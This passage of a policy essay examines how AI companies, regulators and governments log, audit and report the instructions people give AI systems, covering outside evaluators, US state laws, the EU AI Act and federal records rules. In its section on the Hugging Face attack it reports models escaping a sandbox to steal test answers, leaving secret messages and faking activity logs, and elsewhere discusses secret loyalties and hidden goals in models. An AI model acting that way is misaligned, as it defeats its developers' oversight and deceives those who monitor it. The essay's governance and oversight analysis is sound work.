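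Encouragingly, the transcripts had survived, and people found three incidents within a day once they asked the right question. But they asked it only after another company's disclosure. They were also looking for something software can search for, such as a public web address. An improper order from an executive might contain nothing so distinctive, so a similar search for abuse by staff would probably raise many more false alarms and miss many more cases.

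Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knew of these and similar incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. If the companies had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered them.

### What outside assessors can read and publish

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents gives it unusually broad access. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic could therefore refuse one, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

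METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of frontier AI systems. Its arrangement with OpenAI shows some of the records such work involves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with METR and three other assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. It will choose its own priorities and can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. These all cover a single training run, so the assessment would not include an executive's later requests to a finished model.

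Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would treat outside evaluators much like employees. Another of the four, Apollo Research, tests whether AI models deceive their developers. It will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

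Apollo's agreement also prohibits publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Under a rule like this, if an engineer told an assessor that an executive had ordered a safety check removed, the assessor might have to leave that out. An authenticated log entry containing the order could provide the independent evidence needed to publish it.

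Companies and evaluators have argued over such terms in private. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to their rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another source told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risks can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

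The companies did not deny limiting publication. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), summarising the Reuters report, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

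METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that such relationships can affect a report. It assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models and some non-public information, and made compromises in doing so. It offered the companies a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without publicity, and objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

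Each of these choices is defensible in a voluntary pilot, since a company that feared embarrassment might have refused to take part. But letting companies leave silently would defeat the purpose of auditing executives' instructions. The companies most likely to leave would be those whose leaders had something to hide, and the public would not know they had left.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. Under the standards for accountants, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Others distrust evaluators for political reasons.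 In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR could address most concerns about friendships by keeping the staff involved away from the relevant assessments. It also does not have to take money from the companies it assesses. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although AI companies do give it free access to their models. The problem of authority is harder for METR to solve. An assessor whose access depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to avoid a fight over any single finding, even if its staff are scrupulous. A contract could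 reduce that pressure by fixing the length of access in advance and requiring public notice if either side ends it early.

### Regulators can lose access too

A government agency can exist without a company's support, but it may still need the company to grant it access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A company can refuse an agency that has no legal power to demand records, just as it can refuse a private assessor.

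An agency also has superiors. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may not have changed any of the centre's findings. But if the centre ever read instructions that government officials had given to an AI system, it might have to tell those officials' colleagues what it had found before it told anyone else.

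### Total research transparency

A more radical approach would not rely on a few trusted readers. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's central mechanism, which the group calls "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, and run any experiment that any researcher can run. This would include access to training code, model designs and data on how performance grows with scale. If one side disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

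No company could dismiss such a large group of readers or edit their reports. Anyone who tried to train a secret loyalty into a model would have to do it in front of rival researchers, who would have good reason to look for it. But the rule covers only what researchers can see, and a chief executive's private conversation with an agent may not be visible to any of them, so companies would have to open their instruction logs as well. The plan would also expose the material companies most want to protect. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

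Cotra, who ran the process behind METR's risk report, later made a narrower argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that people are discussing "verifying" and "auditing" before there is much to verify. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that others can help develop standards and do not have to rely on an assessor's private judgement.

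The same argument applies to instruction logs. Reviewers have no agreed standard for when an executive's request to an AI agent becomes improper. If an assessor said only that it had read a company's log and found nothing wrong, the public would not know which requests it considered acceptable. The assessor could at least publish the criteria it used, the share of sessions it read, and anonymised examples of requests it found hard to judge.

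## What must AI companies record and report today?

AI companies still mostly decide for themselves what to log. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires a developer to record who gave its models which instructions. The state laws require safety plans, summaries and incident reports. The EU will require event logs, but only for AI systems with listed uses such as hiring, and not before December 2027.

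### The three American state laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, an amendment removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements.

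Internal use is therefore covered, but the office receives the company's conclusions, not the instructions people gave. SB 53's only explicit retention period requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to keep the redacted information for five years.

The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most abuse by a company's own leaders. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model evading the control of its developer or user, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight", or helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A model that follows an executive's instructions isn't evading control, and the executive is arguably providing the oversight. A company could assess every risk the law covers without asking whether its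 chief executive might misuse the model. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, and all three laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

SB 53 could still help enforce a promise to keep a log. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework stated that the company logs all internal use under verified names, leaving executives out of the log would break the law. The company could drop the promise, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

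SB 53 protects some employees who report something alarming they find in a log. It bars retaliation against "covered" employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, but they need not include an officer or director accused in a report in the regular briefing on it. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who maintains the log's storage might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

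The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* resembles SB 53 but has no section on whistleblowers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and the internal-use summaries. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. New York might therefore be able to ask for the instructions that led to an incident without another law.

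The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further on audits, requiring each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

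The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, including following its own framework. If the framework relies on an instruction log, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for it. If the company keeps no such log, the auditor could recommend one but could not call its absence a violation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws with explicit logging rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. National authorities can demand access to a provider's logs if they give reasons. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to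 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The logs must contain events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. In general, the Act does not say that they must include the wording of an instruction or the name of the person who gave it. It requires logs to identify people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result.

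A company that used AI to screen its own job applicants would have to keep these logs, because hiring is a listed use. AI research is not listed, so the rules would generally not cover an instruction telling an automated researcher to alter the next model's training data.

Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code's deadlines: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Companies must keep the related documents for at least five years. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino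 Lena, 2026) points out that the code specifies the steps at which companies must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92, and require a company to correct a problem or withdraw the model under Article 93. The Commission could use Article 91 to request an instruction log relevant to one of the company's duties, but only if the company had kept one and not deleted it.

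| Law | Must instructions be logged? | For how long? | Who may demand the log? | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No period for logs; five years for redacted material | No specific power; the Attorney General can investigate | Yes, through summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | No | As in California | No specific power; the state office can add reporting rules | Yes, through summaries |
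| Illinois (from 2027) | No | As in California; audit reports for the model's deployment plus five years | An auditor hired by the company, from 2028, if the audit needs it | Yes, through summaries and audits |
| EU, general-purpose models | No | Five years for incident documents under the code | The Commission, to check compliance | Disputed for unreleased models |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Events, but not necessarily instructions | At least six months | National authorities | Yes, for a listed use such as hiring |

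In the earlier example of the disabled bulk-copy alert, none of these laws would have required the company to record the chief operating officer's edit to the system prompt. If someone had then stolen the model, the American laws would have required a report only if the theft led to death or injury, or the case met another part of the definition. The EU's code would more likely have required a report, because it counts a serious cybersecurity breach as an incident, but the company might still have blamed the agent in that report.

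### The dispute over the Hugging Face attack

The first major test of these reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting them to the outside, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

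At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of them require actual harm, such as death or injury, which left only the fourth. It applies when a model does all of the following:

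- uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring
- does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour
- demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk by the way it does so

KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, since the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. They were less sure whether there had been deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage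 was limited.

In late August, after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research reported more evidence of deception. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to meet, though the third remains doubtful. It also shows a flaw in the rule, because a company may have to investigate an incident thoroughly before anyone can tell whether the company had to report it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

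Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including what prompts the models received, whether they were helpful-only versions and how quickly OpenAI detected the breach. A good instruction log would show the prompts, whether the models were helpful-only and who had approved turning off the filters.

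Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation by METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The researchers therefore could not determine what OpenAI's managers knew in May or what they told staff to do about it.

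OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe of the incident, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and at least one of the models in the attack was unreleased. The severity threshold is also unclear. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office about it.

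The AI Office began requesting information from companies before these legal questions were settled. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The topics included security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". That last topic could lead the office to ask what each company logs about its own staff.

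### Reaching records through an investigation

The United States has no federal law on reporting AI incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House's framework for advanced models also lacked a process for public incident reports. But investigators can sometimes get a company's records under older laws that aren't about AI.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began such an inquiry in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

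The FTC's authority comes from a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that a person approves every risky action its agents take, the FTC can investigate whether that is true. It can compel the company to produce internal records and its executives to answer questions. Instruction logs could be relevant evidence even though no law required the company to create them.

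A company that receives a subpoena also has to suspend routine deletion of relevant files, because destroying records to obstruct a federal inquiry is a crime. This doesn't preserve conversations it had already deleted, or those it never stored because of a zero data retention contract, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts or outputs. The FTC has to suspect a consumer protection violation before it investigates, and an executive's order to plant a secret loyalty in a model might not look like one until customers had used it.

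California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success, according to Mission Local. Legal powers matter here because a company can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena. Investigations are useful after something has gone wrong, but they are a poor substitute for routine record-keeping because nobody knows in advance which records investigators will need.

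### Proposals to record and report more

GovAI's brief comes closest to proposing a logging law. It recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to attribute actions to particular agents. Developers would report near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigators would examine the serious ones. A rule on preserving data would be the natural place to require developers to keep the exact text of instructions and the verified identity of whoever gave them. If actions were attributed only to an agent, investigators could not tell who had instructed it, as in the earlier example, where the trail ended at sub-agent C.

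Near misses belong on that list. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as any event that caused or could have caused harm. By that definition, the officer's disabled alert would be an incident even if nobody had copied a file. Arnold and Llerena similarly want reporting to depend on whether an event reveals something new about the risks, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure.

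In April 2025, before any of the three state laws passed, Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on the governance of internal deployment. It warned that a company could use powerful unreleased systems without outsiders knowing, and that a small group might gain great power that way. It recommended that companies adopt policies on who may use such systems and for what purposes, set up internal bodies to oversee them, and share selected information with governments. A usage policy of this kind would give auditors a standard for judging whether a particular person should have given an instruction, which the state laws don't provide.

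A framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, October 2026). Someone would most likely plant a secret loyalty during this development work. How much the disclosures would help in checking executives would depend on their detail. A figure for the share of research that AI leads, like the one Anthropic has published, shows how much the company depends on its agents but not who directs them.

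Others would build on the existing laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. It recommends that California strengthen outside assessment, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But Carnegie's approach needs a rule on what records to keep, because without those records public bodies can't verify much about how leaders use AI.

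OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, though it opposed an earlier and stricter state bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A new California bill would place independent auditors inside AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would require incident reports and independent audits, and would override some state law, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

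### Cost, trade secrets and regulators' capacity

Companies object that wider duties would cost too much, and storage is the easiest part of that cost to estimate. Suppose a company runs a million sessions a day and each produces 200 kilobytes of text:

1,000,000 × 200 kilobytes = 200 gigabytes a day, or 73 terabytes a year

Keeping five years of sessions would take 365 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost about $88,000 a year. If sessions were ten times as long, storage would still cost less than $1 million a year, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

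The larger burden is the staff time needed to investigate incidents and write reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice while they deal with an incident and a full report afterwards, and report less urgent matters at regular intervals. They also warn against tying reporting duties only to voluntary risk assessments, because a company could avoid reporting by assessing less. A duty to log would be harder to avoid this way because it would apply whether or not anyone had looked for a problem.

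In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that disclosure rules can fail to produce useful information and may expose companies to lawsuits. He would prefer a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replies that a well-designed reporting system reduces the legal risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. For instruction logs, both could be right. A log would help a company if its managers had behaved well and hurt it otherwise, which is largely the purpose of keeping one. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. They should not protect an executive who deliberately gave an improper order.

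Trade secrets are a better reason to restrict who reads a log than to avoid keeping one. The state laws already let companies redact published documents, and they exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Illinois's rules for auditors show how an outsider could read sensitive instructions without taking copies. Under this secrecy, the public learns very little. From 2027, California will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will include only anonymised and combined information.

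The shortage of expert staff in state agencies is harder to fix. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security threats, and that a report is of little use if it stays in an agency that cannot act on it. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the states' laws, which should help pay for staff. Illinois also leaves much of the detailed checking to company-paid auditors.

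Sharing information would also help, but state laws differ on this. New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not those summaries. If California officials received a summary showing that executives were bypassing their company's controls, they might have no clear authority to send it to a federal agency with the staff to investigate.

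## What changes when the principal is a government?

When a government official gives an AI system an instruction, the company that built the system may never learn what the official asked. The laws on AI companies don't solve this problem, and the three American state laws exclude lawful federal activity. If a log exists, the agency that holds it usually employs the officials whose instructions should be checked.

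The stakes are also higher than in a company because governments can use force. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI systems in their place might have obeyed.

### Why the company often cannot see government use

Government contracts often require zero data retention, according to Forethought, so the AI provider keeps no copies. Governments have a legitimate reason to want this, since spies would obviously target a contractor's archive of military prompts. But if an official gave an improper order, the company would have no record to show a court. A classified network can have the same effect even if the contract doesn't require zero retention, because the model runs on computers cut off from the company's own, and only people with a security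 clearance and permission can read what officials typed. Some agencies also get a model through another firm, which builds it into its own product and deals with the users.

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude in the operation. The military had access to Claude through Palantir, a data company. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether Claude had been used. Anthropic disputed this and said the conversation had been about its usage policies, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026).

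Neither account establishes whether Anthropic could have looked up the answer itself. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*, the company said it could not comment on any specific operation, "classified or otherwise", which could mean that it didn't know or that it wasn't free to say. It added that all uses of Claude must comply with its policies and that it works with its partners to ensure this. A company that can't look this up itself has to rely on its partners' records or on what they tell it.

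An administration official told Axios that Anthropic's question about how its model was used had caused "real concerns" because it suggested the company might disapprove, and that the Pentagon would re-evaluate the partnership. A supplier that asks how officials use its model may therefore lose the customer, even if its contract allows the question. For this reason, government instructions need to be reviewed by someone who isn't trying to sell the government anything.

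### Forethought's proposals for government logs

Forethought wants the United States to require comprehensive logging of government AI use and to designate the logs as federal records, which agencies may not delete at will. Under its proposal, software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, which could be a congressional committee or something similar to the court that reviews surveillance requests in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security work.

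These brief suggestions leave much for a law to settle, including how long agencies keep the logs and who writes the rules for flagging. "Suspicious AI behaviour" is also too narrow for an instruction log. If a minister asks an agent to list the minister's critics and it does, the agent is behaving as instructed, so the request itself would have to trigger the flag.

Forethought thinks new rules on government AI are achievable because Congress must pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and members can add provisions to them. It also argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than human officials, since they automatically create records that other AI systems can read. That advantage depends on someone outside the agency having access to the records.

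*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains why whoever reads the logs should be outside the executive branch. The National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and agencies' own testers have good reason to look for models that favour a developer or a foreign power, but no such incentive to look for a model that favours the officials they work for. Their evaluations are classified, and no independent party repeats them. The executive branch also has leverage over AI companies through chip export licences, antitrust enforcement and contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of these companies, each worth up to $200 million.

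FAI therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator, either in the GAO or in a new body with similar protection from the executive. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions.

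The same reasoning applies to instruction logs, because an agency has little reason to search its own log for improper orders from the top. FAI also describes how a company that depends on the government may guess what officials would like and bias its model accordingly, without anyone telling it to. No log would reveal that bias, so finding it would require testing the model, and the tests would have to involve more than asking it questions. FAI cites an experiment in which auditors found a hidden goal only when they had access to the model's weights and training data.

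### Do officials' prompts already count as federal records?

Some do, but the agency makes most of the decisions. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and essential transactions. Information is a federal record if it meets both of these conditions:

- the agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business
- the agency preserved it, or should preserve it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the value of the information

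The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies this definition to AI. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August 2026. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency has saved it in its own system and employees have shared it or used it for official purposes beyond their own convenience. The agency has not necessarily "received" a prompt that exists only in a ChatGPT or Claude account. If the contract also requires zero data retention, the agency and the AI provider may both lack a copy.

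The guidance is least helpful on audit trails, which are the closest thing most agencies have to an instruction log. An agency may record everything its employees do with an AI system, but keeping that trail doesn't make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee. This works badly as a check on senior officials, because the trail gets legal protection only after somebody becomes suspicious, and by then the agency may have deleted it. The National Archives also notes that some products let users switch the trail on and off.

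Even when prompts qualify as records, agencies can sometimes delete them soon after use. Agencies may destroy a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, as soon as they no longer need it. They may destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create the next one. If an official asked an AI system to choose 50 charities for tax audits, starting with those that have criticised the government, the finished list would be a record. But the agency could call the prompt an intermediary record and delete it, leaving a list that doesn't show how the charities were chosen. The guidance tells agencies to document substantive decisions, and the choice of criterion is plainly one, but each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what counts.

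The National Archives lists five common uses of AI: research questions, summaries, first drafts, meeting transcripts and revisions. None involves an agent that acts on an order. An instruction to cancel a grant or close someone's account looks much more like an essential transaction than a research question does, and the National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. The National Archives of Australia likewise tells agencies that they need not keep every prompt, but it asks them to keep outputs that provide evidence of a high-risk or sensitive activity, along with any prompts needed to put records in context.

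Forethought's proposal would remove the uncertainty, since agencies can dispose of federal records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Congress would still have to set a minimum retention period, because otherwise an agency could treat its logs as transitory and delete them within months.

### The fight over the president's records

The Federal Records Act has never covered presidential records. Congress passed a separate law for those, the Presidential Records Act of 1978, after the dispute over Richard Nixon's tapes. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) explains how the 1978 law works. The public owns the records that presidents and their staff create in their official duties. A sitting president controls access to them but may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. When a president leaves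 office, the National Archives takes custody, and the public must wait at least five years to see the records, or up to 12 for some categories. Courts and congressional committees can obtain them sooner by subpoena, although a current or former president may claim privilege.

The law covers electronic records, so a prompt that documents an official decision would probably count. On 1 April 2026, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the law unconstitutional and concluded that the president need not comply. The office's opinions bind the executive branch by custom, but not the courts. Days later, according to KRDO, an American television station, the White House counsel issued replacement guidance for staff that covered only email and text messages, which would have left out prompts typed into a chatbot.

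On 20 May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered most White House staff to keep preserving records under the Presidential Records Act (CBS News, *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*). The order doesn't apply to President Trump or Vice President Vance personally (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*). Bates pointed out that staff must still preserve records the president creates and passes to them (quoted in The Daily Record, 2026).

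That reasoning works as long as presidents act through people. If a president typed an instruction directly into an AI system and no staff member received it, the court's order would not clearly protect that instruction. The Act would still require the president to preserve it, if the Act is valid.

Hallas (2026), in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, reported that an appeals court sharply questioned the administration's argument when it heard the case on 16 October. No news of a ruling had appeared by early December. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Congress has no power to regulate the president's papers. The Congressional Research Service replies that the Supreme Court upheld a similar law about Nixon's records in 1977. It adds that the Office overlooked what may be Congress's best argument, the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for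 federal property.

If the administration wins, Congress may be unable to make the White House log its instructions to AI. Logging requirements for agencies would be at less legal risk, because the dispute concerns the office of the president. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer quoted in NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), thinks Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" law on preserving records. He objects more to giving Congress automatic access and presuming that records will become public. By that standard, Forethought's logging requirement, if applied to the White House, would be easier to defend than its automatic flags to congressional committees.

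### What officials' released prompts have shown

In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. The magazine said this was believed to be the first test anywhere of whether such laws cover chatbots (Willison, 2025, *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*).

Kyle's department had first refused a request for the whole history. Only his official chats counted as information the department "held". DSIT's *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) explains that the account also contained personal chats, and that separating the two in the exported data would cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. The department suggested a narrower request for a plain text copy of the official chats, and granted it a month later.

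The chats released in DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) were harmless. The minister asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" means. He also asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. But the department had decided which chats were official, and an outsider could not check whether it had left any out.

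The precedent had little effect. When someone asked for the official prompts of four other ministers, DSIT (2025) refused, saying that finding and removing exempt material would be a "grossly oppressive burden". In May it also refused a request for the chatbot records of ministers across the government (DSIT, *Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025). These requests would be much easier to answer if logs stored the user's role with each entry and official work stayed in official accounts.

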